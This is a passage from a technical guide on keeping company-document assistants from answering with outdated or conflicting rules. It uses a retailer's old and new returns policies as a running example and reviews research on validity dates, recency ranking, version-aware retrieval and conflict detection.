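The Wikipedia experiments by Ouyang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how archiving old rules would affect errors. In the earlier invented example, 20 questions returned only an old rule and 20 returned both versions, and Llama 70B's error rates implied about 19 wrong answers. If the retailer archived every old rule and the search found the current one for all 40 questions, the model's 4% error rate with current passages would imply about 2 wrong answers. If the search still found no current rule for the first 20, the total would be about 7, because the model answered 29% of questions wrongly when it had no passages. The retailer should therefore check that the search can find the new policy before archiving the old one.

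## Recording when a document applies and what replaced it

The retailer needs to know the last day anyone can claim a refund under its 2023 returns policy before it can safely archive the document. The file's creation and modification dates won't show this.

### The dates a record needs

A usable record shows when the document was created and last modified, and separately when the rule in it applies. The effective date is the first day the rule applies and the end date is the last. Together they form the rule's validity interval. The record also needs a review date, by which someone should check the document, and a supersession link, which names the document that replaced it.

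An older document can remain in force after a newer one has been written. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Chinese municipal guideline from 2023 that remained in force until it expired in May 2025, when a document from 2024 replaced it. The retailer's 30-day policy was likewise ready in January 2026 but applied only from 1 March, so an assistant that preferred the newest document would have wrongly refused refunds for two months.

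A date range also has to specify which event it applies to, such as the purchase or the claim. If earlier purchases keep the old terms, the 2023 policy covers purchases made up to 28 February and claims on those purchases until 29 April. If the record contained only "ends 28 February", an agent might refuse a valid claim in March.

The next table fills in a record for each of the retailer's documents as they stood before the clean-up. The dates are invented.

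| | Returns policy, 2023 | Returns policy, 2026 | Help article | Regional contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 13 March 2023 | 9 January 2026 | Unknown | 3 March 2023 |
| Last modified | 1 April 2023 | 1 March 2026 | Unknown | 5 May 2026 |
| Purchases covered | 1 April 2023 to 28 February 2026 | From 1 March 2026 | Same as the policy it explains | 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2027 |
| Last day to claim | 29 April 2026 | None set | Same as the policy it explains | 30 May 2027 |
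| Next review | 1 April 2025 (missed) | 1 March 2027 | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Customers covered | All outside the contract region | All outside the contract region | Not stated | Contract region only |
| Link | Replaced by the 2026 policy | Replaces the 2023 policy | Explains the 2023 policy | Overrides both policies in its region |
| Owner | Returns department | Returns department | Nobody | Sales team |

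The clause has the newest modification date because someone replaced a blurred scan in May 2026, but the rule did not change. The most useful entry for the help article is a link to the policy it explains, because software can then alert the web team on the day that policy ends.

A long document, such as the construction contract, needs a record for each clause that can change separately, because its clauses can end on different dates. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attaches validity intervals to clauses for this reason. Its test documents include successive versions of a refund policy that share most of their text, but the refund window falls from 30 days to 14.

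### Three hospitals and the review date

Many policies have a review date, but few have an end date. The review date is an unreliable substitute because organisations disagree about what happens when it passes, as documents from three English hospital trusts show.

The cover of Salford Royal's *National Clinical Guidance Policy* (Downey, 2008) gives a review date of March 2011 and marks the document "no longer authorised for use after this date", so the policy lapses unless someone renews it. The Nottingham trust NUH only advises staff to be cautious when using a clinical guideline after its review date. In Doncaster, the policy *NICE Guidance* (Harrison and Hall, 2017) was due for review in May 2020, but the trust extended the date to December 2022 and added a notice that the policy was under review and "still fit for purpose".

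Software that hid every document on its review date would be right in Salford, too strict in Nottingham and wrong in Doncaster. At the Veterans Health Administration, where overdue directives stay in force, it would have hidden a third of the agency's directives. Each record therefore needs another field stating whether a missed review ends the rule, adds a warning or changes nothing.

The Doncaster cover sheet is otherwise a good model. It gives separate dates for writing, approval and issue, names the version the document replaces, and requires staff to log a review even if they changed nothing. It also warns that a printed copy is valid for only 24 hours, because the trust guarantees only the version on its website. An assistant's index is also a copy, so by that standard it would need to be refreshed every day.

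The Salford sheet shows how such records go wrong. Its "Replaces" field is blank. The cover dates issue 4 to January 2008, but the top of every page gives September 2009. A program that extracts "the date" from this file could pick either date or the review date.

### Whether a model can use the dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether including correct dates in the prompt is enough for a model to choose the right answer. They took 50 recommendations for which official sources clearly showed when the old advice stopped applying. Each model received the same old document and question twice, with only the evaluation date (the date on which the question was supposedly asked) changed. In one prompt, the date fell while the old advice was still valid. In the other, it fell after the advice had been replaced. The model chose between the old answer and the current one, and ideally it would pick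 the old answer for the earlier date and the current one for the later date.

The researchers scored each model by how much less often it chose the old answer once the advice had ended:

G = R(valid) − R(ended)

R is the share of the 50 questions for which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0, whichever answer it chooses more often.

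The test used three formats. The first gave only the dates, while the other two also stated when the old advice stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

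With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. Once the prompt stated when the advice ended, Qwen 72B switched correctly on all 50 with either a sentence or a table, and Llama 70B did so on 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

The model did poorly with dates alone partly because a document's date and today's date don't show whether anything changed in between. It had to know about the change from its training. Dates alone are even less useful for a company's own rules, because changes to those rules are unlikely to be in the training data.

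The good results may not transfer fully either, because the model had only two options and could reach the current answer by rejecting the old one. Telling an assistant that the 60-day rule has ended doesn't give it the new limit of 30 days, so the prompt needs to include both facts.

The researchers also examined how the date affected the answer inside the two large models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of numbers, called its internal state, at each position in the text. The researchers copied the state at the evaluation date from the prompt where the advice was still valid into the prompt where it had expired. This moved the model's preference towards the old answer about as much as changing the date in the prompt did. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect.

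This experiment shows that the evaluation date can determine the answer, but not why models fail on some questions, because it used at most 20 questions per model, all of which the model had already handled correctly. The same parts of the model also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. This suggests that the models compare today's date with an end date when they have both, so an application should supply the end date.

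For the retailer, the application could add a line to the old policy in the prompt: "Covers purchases up to 28 February 2026. Replaced by the returns policy of 1 March 2026." It could also compare the dates in code and leave the old policy out. This is the better option when the record is complete, particularly with a small model, because the model may treat 26 April as earlier than 28 February and ordinary code won't.

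### Ranking documents by age

Many companies don't have end dates and use a document's age instead. A recency score mixes similarity with age, so that a newer document can outrank a slightly closer match. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age / h)

The half-life *h* is the number of days the age part takes to halve. Grofsky's default is 14 days, which suits security logs. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), the agent software OpenClaw uses 30 days. Company policies change more slowly, so the next table uses 365 days. In its example, a customer asks about refunds on 31 March 2026, and the software measures age from the file's modification date.

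| Document | Similarity | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, 2023 | 0.86 | 3 years | 0.602 + 0.038 = 0.64 |
| Returns policy, 2026 | 0.80 | 30 days | 0.560 + 0.283 = 0.84 |
| Returns policy, 2023, re-saved yesterday | 0.86 | 1 day | 0.602 + 0.299 = 0.90 |

A score based on the last-modified date ranks the current policy first only until someone edits the old file, even just to correct a comma. Copying files to a new system can have the same effect on thousands of documents at once. Using the effective date instead would prevent this, but a company that has recorded effective dates can probably record end dates too.

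A less obvious fault of the formula is that the newer document's advantage shrinks as both documents age. If nobody changes either file, the 2023 policy will again rank above the 2026 policy once the newer one is a little over two and a half years old. The retailer's assistant would then return to the 60-day rule in late 2028.

Multiplying similarity by the age factor avoids this, because the ratio between the two scores then stays the same. But *Time-Decayed Vector Search* notes that multiplication penalises old items more heavily. The regional clause also dates from 2023. It is the correct rule for its customers, but at three years old and with a similarity of 0.85, it would score 0.11 against 0.76 for the 2026 policy.

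Grofsky's own tests show modest gains. On 4,500 reports of software vulnerabilities, ordinary similarity search did not place the newest relevant report in the top ten for any of five questions. The recency score did so for two questions when age had 30% of the weight, and for three when it had 70%. With the 70% weight, the share of relevant results in the top ten fell from 84% to 68%. On a collection of login records, the default settings found nothing new, and only retuned settings worked.

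The newest report was also among the 50 most similar documents for only one of the five questions. A re-ranker that receives only those 50 can't promote a document outside them, so the first search has to take age into account too.

Ouyang and colleagues found a larger benefit and a larger drawback on Wikipedia. When their search engine ranked older articles lower, the share of questions with an outdated article in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current article also fell, from 87% to 70%. For a company, the harm from losing the current rule may outweigh the benefit of removing an old one, because models do worst when they have only the old version.

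Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect on answers. Their re-ranker gave equal weight to similarity and to the document's year, plus a small bonus for explicit wording about supersession:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession wording

The recency score runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. For each question, the index had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the poisoning rate fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points from a starting range of 61 to 70% across two models and two subjects, medicine and law, but it stayed above 50% in every case. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the benchmark's four subjects, which was worse than ordinary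 search.

In an earlier, idealised version of the test, poisoning fell to zero for GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers don't treat that as a realistic estimate, and companies shouldn't either.

Some re-rankers use a language model to rank passages, and these may favour recent dates even without a formula that does so. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each question. They then added invented publication dates, with the newest on the lowest-ranked passage, and had the models rank the passages again. Every model moved passages with recent dates up, in one case by 95 places. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the rejected passage a new date and the preferred one an old date reversed the choice 25% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 9% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

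These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible. In the evaluation-date experiment, bare dates did little to help models decide whether a rule still applied, but here they influenced which passage the models rated as more relevant. A company that shows dates to such a re-ranker should check that old rules still in force, such as the regional clause, remain near the top.

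### Searching by version and by link

Software can also record versions instead of guessing from age. In VersionRAG, a system by Huwiler and colleagues, a language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts its title and version. The software then groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and labels every passage with its version. It also compares consecutive versions and stores a description of each change. When someone asks about a version, the system searches only passages with that label, and when someone asks what changed, it searches the descriptions.

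VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, compared with 58% for a standard system using the same model. On the 20 questions that named a version, the scores were 100% and 55%. The gain depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored only 55% overall, compared with 47% for the standard system.

The retailer couldn't use VersionRAG as is, because the system needs a version label near the start of each document and can't determine which version was current on a given date. Customers ask what they can return today without naming a policy version, so the purchase date must first be matched to a version, which requires validity intervals.

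Nam and colleagues search by date instead. Their method gives a clause the top score for time if it was valid on the date in question, and a lower score the further that date is from the nearest end of the clause's validity interval. For a kettle bought on 26 April, the distance is 0 days to the 2026 policy and 57 days to the 2023 policy. The method improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%, but a language model had written the questions and regulations used in the test.

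The gradual penalty makes sense when dates are uncertain, but it is too lenient when they are known, because a rule that ended yesterday is just as invalid as one that ended ten years ago.

A supersession link can recover a rule that the search missed. The search may miss a replacement document because it uses different words from the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether a drug approval is still valid. The search finds the approval but misses the later recall notice because its vocabulary is different. In the retailer's refund case, software that followed the link from the old policy to its replacement would have added the 30-day rule to the prompt, however low it ranked in the search results.

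### Hard expiry, lowered rank and warnings

Once a record shows that a document no longer applies, the software can exclude it from the search, rank it lower or pass it to the model with a warning.

Exclusion, or hard expiry, is the only one of these that guarantees the old text stays out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues chose it for their system, which answers questions about Chinese government documents. They argue that a high similarity score can cancel out a lowered rank but can't override a filter. In the retailer example, a high similarity score cancels out the recency score in 2028.

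When documents are filtered by field, one wrong field can remove the right document completely. A system that only ranked it lower might still find it. Wang and colleagues therefore let a field exclude a document only when the software's confidence that it extracted the field correctly is above a threshold. Otherwise, the field only changes the ranking. If the filters leave too little evidence, the system relaxes them one at a time in a fixed order. If that fails, it tells the user what information is missing.

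Hard expiry can also remove a rule that is still in force for some people. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules. If the old rules had an end date of 2020, those students would be given the wrong requirements. The filter has to compare the rule's interval with the date that matters for that rule, such as the date of enrolment or purchase, not with today's date.

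The evidence that filtering improves answers is encouraging, but the effect of filtering is hard to separate from other causes. On 200 questions about a collection of some 73,000 documents, Wang and colleagues' system scored 97.7 out of 100, and Google's hosted search service, without any added rules about versions, scored 88.1. The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and the two products used different models and indexes. Google's service scored zero on 15 questions, but on 8 of them it returned nothing or gave no citation. Those 8 could account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points between the systems. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors came from outdated versions.

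A warning keeps the document available, which suits cases where it may still be right. The warning works only if its text reaches the model, and the evaluation-date results suggest that small models will often ignore it. Wang and colleagues decided against writing notices such as "superseded by X" into the stored text, partly because the software would have to reprocess the older versions whenever a new document arrived. A company can avoid this reprocessing by storing the status as a field and having the application write the notice when it builds the prompt.

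For most companies, a sensible arrangement would be:

- exclude a document when its owner has confirmed that it has ended for everyone, or for the person asking
- add a warning when its review is overdue but the rule stays in force
- lower its rank when the dates are missing or came from a program that nobody has checked.

Missing dates need care because software may treat an undated document as always valid. The system in *post-graph-rag* (2026) sensibly discards vague dates, because a wrong date is worse than none, but it then treats a fact without dates as valid at all times. That may work for a series of novels, one of the uses the paper mentions, but in a company it would make the undated help article valid forever. "Unknown" should be a separate status, and an agent that pays out money shouldn't use documents with that status.

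Whichever method a company chooses, the system has to check whether a document applies when the assistant retrieves it. Shen and colleagues point out that a store can mark a record as invalid and still return it, unless something checks the mark when the record is read. A weekly job that removes expired documents could leave the 2023 policy in use for six days after it ended.

An excluded document should remain available for questions about the past. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes software that keeps old facts instead of deleting them. It stores when each fact started and stopped being valid and what replaced it, but normal searches return only current facts. The retailer needs something similar to answer a customer who asks in July why the shop refunded a purchase in February.

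### Who keeps the records true

A program can suggest the dates, but the subject's owner should be responsible for them, because only that person knows whether an old rule still covers anyone. In Wang and colleagues' system, a model extracts the fields and people review them. The researchers list this continuing review as a drawback of the design. Huwiler and colleagues warn that extracting a document's version incorrectly affects every later step and may force the company to rebuild the whole index.

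The best time to end an old rule is when someone approves its replacement. The approver knows the start date, the old document and the exceptions, and will have forgotten some of this a year later. The publishing system can block a new policy until the approver names the document it replaces and gives that document's end date, or confirms that it replaces nothing. A required field would have caught the blank "Replaces" line in Salford. Someone could still enter "none" to save time, so a second person should check policies that involve money or access.

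Software can look for records that can't be right:

- an end date before the start date
- a document with a replacement but no end date
- a link to a document that no longer exists
- two rules of the same kind that cover the same customers on the same day
- a help article linked to a policy that has ended.

These checks find inconsistencies, but they can't show whether a consistent record is correct. If the returns department enters 1 May instead of 1 March as the changeover date in both policies, the intervals still fit together and the agent overpays for two months. Someone has to compare a sample of records with the signed decisions to find such errors. The audit sample can be used for this, since the auditor already asks each owner whether the rule is in force and only needs to ask for the dates as well.

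## Finding and handling contradictions between documents

A program can find rules that clash by checking their recorded dates and scopes, but many memos and help pages lack this information. A person or a program has to compare the text of those documents to find contradictions. A company can search its whole document store in advance, or compare only the passages the assistant retrieves for a question.

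### Searching the whole store

1. A language model rewrites each document as short claims that make sense on their own, including who and when they cover. For example: "Outside the contract region, customers can return purchases made since 1 March 2026 within 30 days."
2. For each document, the software finds the 20 or so most similar documents.
3. A model compares the claims in each pair and judges whether both could apply to one customer on the same day without conflict.
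4. The software sends each conflict to the subject's owner.

The second step keeps the work manageable by comparing each document only with its 20 nearest neighbours. A store of 10,000 documents has about 50 million possible pairs, but this step leaves about 100,000 to check if most neighbours are mutual. It misses conflicts between documents with different wording, such as the police department's two rules on uniforms.

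Each alert should quote the two conflicting sentences, and a person should check the quotes. *MAGIC* (2025) found that models had more trouble locating a conflict than detecting that one existed.

### How many alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 pairs conflict. A detector with 80% recall finds 800 of the 1,000 real conflicts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 pairs, the owners receive 4,950 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is:

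precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of pairs that conflict, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate.

| Pairs that conflict | False-alarm rate | Conflicts found | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 80 | 500 | 14% |

At ten minutes per alert, owners would spend about 960 hours on the alerts in the first row and about 216 on those in the second. Perfect recall would add only 200 detected conflicts in either row, so reducing false alarms usually matters more than improving recall. Documents about payments or access may justify a more sensitive setting.

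A conflict detector can realistically be expected to wrongly flag about 5% of the document pairs that don't conflict. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that found 85.6% of conflicting pairs, and 92.1% of the pairs it flagged did conflict. Together with its overall accuracy of 90.8%, these figures imply that about 42% of the test pairs conflicted and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. If only 1% of pairs conflicted and the detector's error rates stayed the same, just 14% of the pairs it flagged would be real conflicts. A vendor's precision figure, the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, therefore means little unless the vendor also reports what share of the test pairs conflicted.

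The detector saves money by using a language model only for pairs that a small classifier cannot classify with confidence. At the paper's prices, checking 100,000 pairs would cost about $256, compared with $680 for using the language model on every pair. But the language model alone was 95.1% accurate, and the $424 saved is small compared with the cost of hundreds of hours of review.

Grouping alerts about the same conflict saves more of the owners' time. Several copies of the 60-day rule may each conflict with the 2026 policy, but the returns department needs to decide only once. The software should also remember dismissed pairs until one of the documents changes. After the first full search, a new policy adds only about 20 pairs to check, or about one false alert if 5% of pairs are wrongly flagged. It makes sense to run that check before publication, while the author is still working on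 the policy.

### Tests on Wikipedia and real privacy policies

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that takes one fact at a time and looks for contradictions elsewhere in Wikipedia. Ordinary fact-checking can stop once it finds support for a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep looking. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title's creation 23 years earlier. A fact-checker that found the correct date first could stop before reaching the table.

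CLAIRE checks a fact using a language model that alternates between searching and reading for up to ten steps. It can look up background to distinguish people with the same name, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person decides whether it is.

CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly sampled facts from the English Wikipedia as contradictory, and people confirmed 23 of them. This suggests that at least 3.3% of the encyclopedia's facts contradict another, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. The 21 unconfirmed alerts were about 3% of the facts checked. At that false-alarm rate, checking 10,000 documents with ten facts each would produce about 3,000 false alerts.

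The researchers also tested CLAIRE on facts for which a simpler search had already found a possible contradiction. It classified 69.3% correctly, barely more than the 69.0% for a method that searched once and asked the model once. CLAIRE did better as an aid to people. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with it than without it, although the researchers had chosen articles that contained several.

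More than half of the confirmed contradictions in the researchers' dataset involved numbers, which is encouraging for finding a 60-day rule that conflicts with a 30-day one. But CLAIRE raised false alarms when two facts came from different periods and the text didn't give the dates. The retailer's two policies could cause the same kind of false alarm if the software extracted "60 days" and "30 days" without the purchase dates each policy covers.

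CLAIRE's main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. The models flagged 120 contradictions within individual policies, and the researchers confirmed 18 of them, counting borderline cases as false.

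Defining "contradiction" precisely in the prompt raised the share of alerts that were real contradictions from 9% to 26% for GPT-5.2 and from 17% to 25% for Gemini. One false alarm raised without the definition was about WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for EU users and directs privacy questions to a US company. Treating the retailer's regional clause as a contradiction would be a similar mistake.

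Only 3 of the 18 real contradictions were found by more than one combination of model and prompt. Using several combinations would therefore find more contradictions than using one, but each would also add false alerts. Nobody had compiled a complete list of contradictions, so the study can't show how many were missed by all the combinations.

### Turning policies into formal logic

Amazon Web Services sells a more formal kind of check. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that language models first translate a policy into if-then rules about named variables, such as months of service. A program called a solver then tests whether the rules can all be true together. The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, but the language models may mistranslate the policy.

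AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example with two rules:

- full-time employees are eligible for leave
- employees with six months' service or less are not eligible for leave.

Two rules conflict if one makes a full-time employee with three months' service eligible and the other makes the same employee ineligible. The tool's quality report lists such conflicts. Until someone fixes them, the tool returns "IMPOSSIBLE" when it checks an answer that involves both rules.

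AWS suggests merging the rules into one that makes full-time employees eligible after more than six months. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the rule on who is ineligible. If an assistant then tells an employee of three months that they qualify, the merged rule doesn't prove the answer wrong. The company should keep the ineligibility rule, since it doesn't conflict with the merged one.

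The retailer's policies show how a contradiction can disappear in translation. A literal translation might be:

- 2023 policy: days since purchase ≤ 60 ⇒ refund allowed
- 2026 policy: days since purchase ≤ 30 ⇒ refund allowed

These rules don't contradict each other, because allowing a refund on day 45 satisfies both. The solver finds the conflict only if the translation of the 2026 policy also includes the rule "days since purchase > 30 ⇒ refund not allowed". A human reader assumes this rule, but the translation may leave it out.

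Once the refusal rule is added, the solver also reports a conflict with the regional clause unless the rule excludes the contract region. The clause is correct, so the owner should add that exception to the 2026 rule rather than delete the clause.

The solver can also miss a conflict when two variables have different names but mean the same thing. If one rule uses "tenureMonths" and another uses "monthsOfService", the solver treats them as unrelated. The tool links every rule to its source statements to help people check the translation.

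AWS recommends a separate policy for each subject. Its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends 10 well-tested rules over 100 untested ones, and advises customers to have a language model turn long narrative documents into if-then rules first. The method therefore suits a small set of rules about refunds or leave better than a search of 10,000 mixed documents. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy, but for recognising correct answers, not for finding conflicting rules.

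### When the retrieved passages disagree

Some contradictions will remain even after a company checks its documents for them in advance. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues in which searches retrieved contradictory evidence for 25% of general questions, even when the question was unambiguous. The rate for company documents may be quite different.

Cattan and colleagues sort disagreements by cause, because each cause calls for a different response.

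| Type | Appropriate response | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | Two pages give the 30-day limit in different words |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers | The limit is 30 days for most customers and 60 in the contract region |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Present the views neutrally | Customer reviews disagree about whether a kettle is noisy |
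| Outdated information | Give the current answer | The 2023 policy allows 60 days and the 2026 policy 30 |
| Misinformation | Ignore the wrong source | A typing error turns 30 days into 300 |

The researchers tested models on 458 questions, with about nine search results each. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the true type of conflict raised the rate by 24 points on average. When the models had to identify the type themselves before answering, the gain was only 9 points.

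Most of the improvement came from questions on which opinions differ. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning the true type of conflict raised its score on those questions from 36% to 88%, but only from 74% to 80% on questions involving outdated and false information. The share of answers containing the correct fact hardly changed. Naming the type helps a model present a disagreement properly, but would probably do much less for a customer who needs the right refund window.

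Newer models still often misidentify the type of conflict between sources. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it correctly for 70.0% of 406 questions. Giving the model more time to reason lowered this to 66.7%.

The researchers also tested 11 "decision models", which choose from fixed options instead of writing text. These were right 50% to 67% of the time and cost far less. When the researchers gave Gemini the quarter of questions that each decision model was least certain about, 8 of the 11 combinations were about as accurate as Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

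Publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' accuracy. This is a concern for company documents, where a date may be the only sign that one of two conflicting rules no longer applies.

### ConflictRAG

ConflictRAG resolves disagreements before the model writes its answer.

1. The search returns five passages, which form ten pairs.
2. The detector checks each pair for a conflict.
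3. The system classifies each conflict as factual, temporal or a difference of opinion.
4. For a factual conflict, a language model scores the passages on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. The system gives more weight to criteria that separate the passages clearly, then picks the best overall. For a temporal conflict it prefers the latest passage, and for opinions it presents every view.
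5. GPT-4o-mini writes the answer, cites its sources and notes the conflict.

Wang and colleagues compared the system with six others. The strongest of the six used a single detailed prompt to make GPT-4o-mini identify, classify and resolve conflicts. The table shows the share of correct answers on three sets of questions. In ConflictQA, the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training. NQ-Conflict contains conflicts that GPT-4o inserted, and AmbigQA has ambiguous questions.

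| Questions | Standard RAG | One detailed prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| AmbigQA | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |

ConflictRAG scored 5 to 6 points higher than the detailed prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers and may have favoured the notes ConflictRAG added, which could explain some of the lead. After removing the notes, the researchers put the lead at 3.1 to 3.7 points. The prompt alone gained 12 to 14 points over standard RAG, so a company should probably try the prompt first.

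*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) includes a simple prompt for detecting conflicts, with three questions: whether any passages give opposite or mutually exclusive conclusions about the same fact, which passages these are, and whether the conflict affects the answer. The third question would prevent needless warnings at the retailer. For example, a ten-day-old order gets the same refund under the 30-day and 60-day rules.

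Preferring the latest passage is riskier. The retailer's regional clause was modified most recently, but its 2026 policy has the latest effective date. A system that goes by effective date would follow the policy and wrongly refuse customers in the contract region. The system needs to check whom each rule covers before it compares dates.

### EvidentialRAG

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, measure how strongly the passages disagree and use the result to decide whether to answer. A small language model reads each passage, extracts its answer and gives it an evidence score. The system treats different wordings of the same answer as one. If a passage supports only one answer, the system calculates:

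belief = e / (e + M), uncertainty = M / (e + M)

Here *e* is the evidence score and M is the number of competing answers. With two answers and a score of 8, a passage's answer has a belief of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is uncertainty.

The system then combines the passages one at a time. If two such passages agree, belief rises to 0.96 and uncertainty falls to 0.04. If they disagree, the conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system adds 60% of that conflict to the uncertainty, which becomes 0.42, and divides the other 40% equally between the two answers.

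The system answers directly below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer at 0.65 or above.

The researchers tested this on questions from a public benchmark, CRAG, whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory.

| System | Responses with an unsupported claim | Conflicts explained properly | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
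| Standard RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Corrective RAG, the strongest baseline, checks the quality of the search results and takes corrective action when they look poor. Part of EvidentialRAG's improvement may come from declining more questions, although its factual accuracy score also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1. On ordinary CRAG questions, EvidentialRAG did about as well as Corrective RAG. But a third of EvidentialRAG's responses to the difficult questions still contained an unsupported claim, which is far too many for an agent that pays out money.

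### Four copies against one current policy

Suppose the retailer's search returns the help article, the 2023 policy, the call-centre script, the regional clause and the 2026 policy. A majority vote would choose 60 days by four to one, but the first three documents all repeat a single decision from 2023, and the regional clause covers different customers.

EvidentialRAG's formulas don't solve this problem, and processing the current policy first instead of last could make the answer worse. If every passage has an evidence score of 8 and the software processes the 2026 policy fifth and last, uncertainty is 0.48. The system would report a disagreement, but it would assign a belief of 0.52 to 60 days and 0.003 to 30 days. If it processes the 2026 policy first, uncertainty falls to 0.02 and the system answers 60 days without reporting the disagreement.

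This happens because the method counts each additional 60-day passage as new evidence, which reduces the uncertainty left by the earlier conflict. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all passages as equally reliable. ConflictRAG has a milder form of the same problem, because its consistency criterion can favour a wrong majority. In tests, removing that criterion lowered ConflictRAG's accuracy in choosing sources by only 2.1%, so a company with many duplicate documents would lose little by leaving it out.

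The retailer's software should count copies of one decision as one source and exclude rules that don't cover the customer. For a customer outside the contract region, this leaves one source for 60 days and one for 30. Uncertainty is then 0.42 in either order, which is high enough for the system to report the conflict. A link showing which document supersedes the other would resolve it.

### How far the results carry over to company documents

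Most of these tests use public facts, so a model may recognise the right answer from its training, which it can't do with a retailer's refund window. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage with DRQA, a benchmark of 568 questions about invented company facts. One question asks how much a fictional supermarket reduced its food waste in a certain quarter.

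Each question comes with one correct document and others that are outdated, false or irrelevant. The outdated documents are six months to three years older than the correct one and read as if they were current. Every document has a date, but none has a label such as "archived".

Without any documents, the three models tested answered no questions correctly. With documents, they did little better.

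| Model | Five documents | Five, with the new method | Ten documents | Ten, with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

Picking a document at random would find the correct one 20% of the time among five and 10% among ten. Ordinary RAG did no better than chance with five documents and about as well as chance with ten. Some answers may have lost marks for incomplete wording, but the models evidently had great trouble choosing the right source.

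The researchers' method first prompts the model to assess whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. As the model writes, the method also measures the model's confidence in its next word given each document alone. It then shifts word choice towards the document with the highest combined confidence and away from the one with the lowest. This helped, but it doesn't directly test whether a document is current, so the 2023 returns policy, which contains a clear, complete answer, would probably score well.

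DRQA is closer to company documents than the public benchmarks are, but its percentages don't predict how a company's assistant would perform. The three models are small, and larger ones would probably do better. DRQA also includes deliberately false documents, which are probably rarer in a company than old copies.

DRQA is easier than real company documents in other ways. Its questions ask for a single fact with one correct answer, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise that two different refund windows are both right. It also supplies the correct document every time, while a real search may miss it.

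### Four ways to respond

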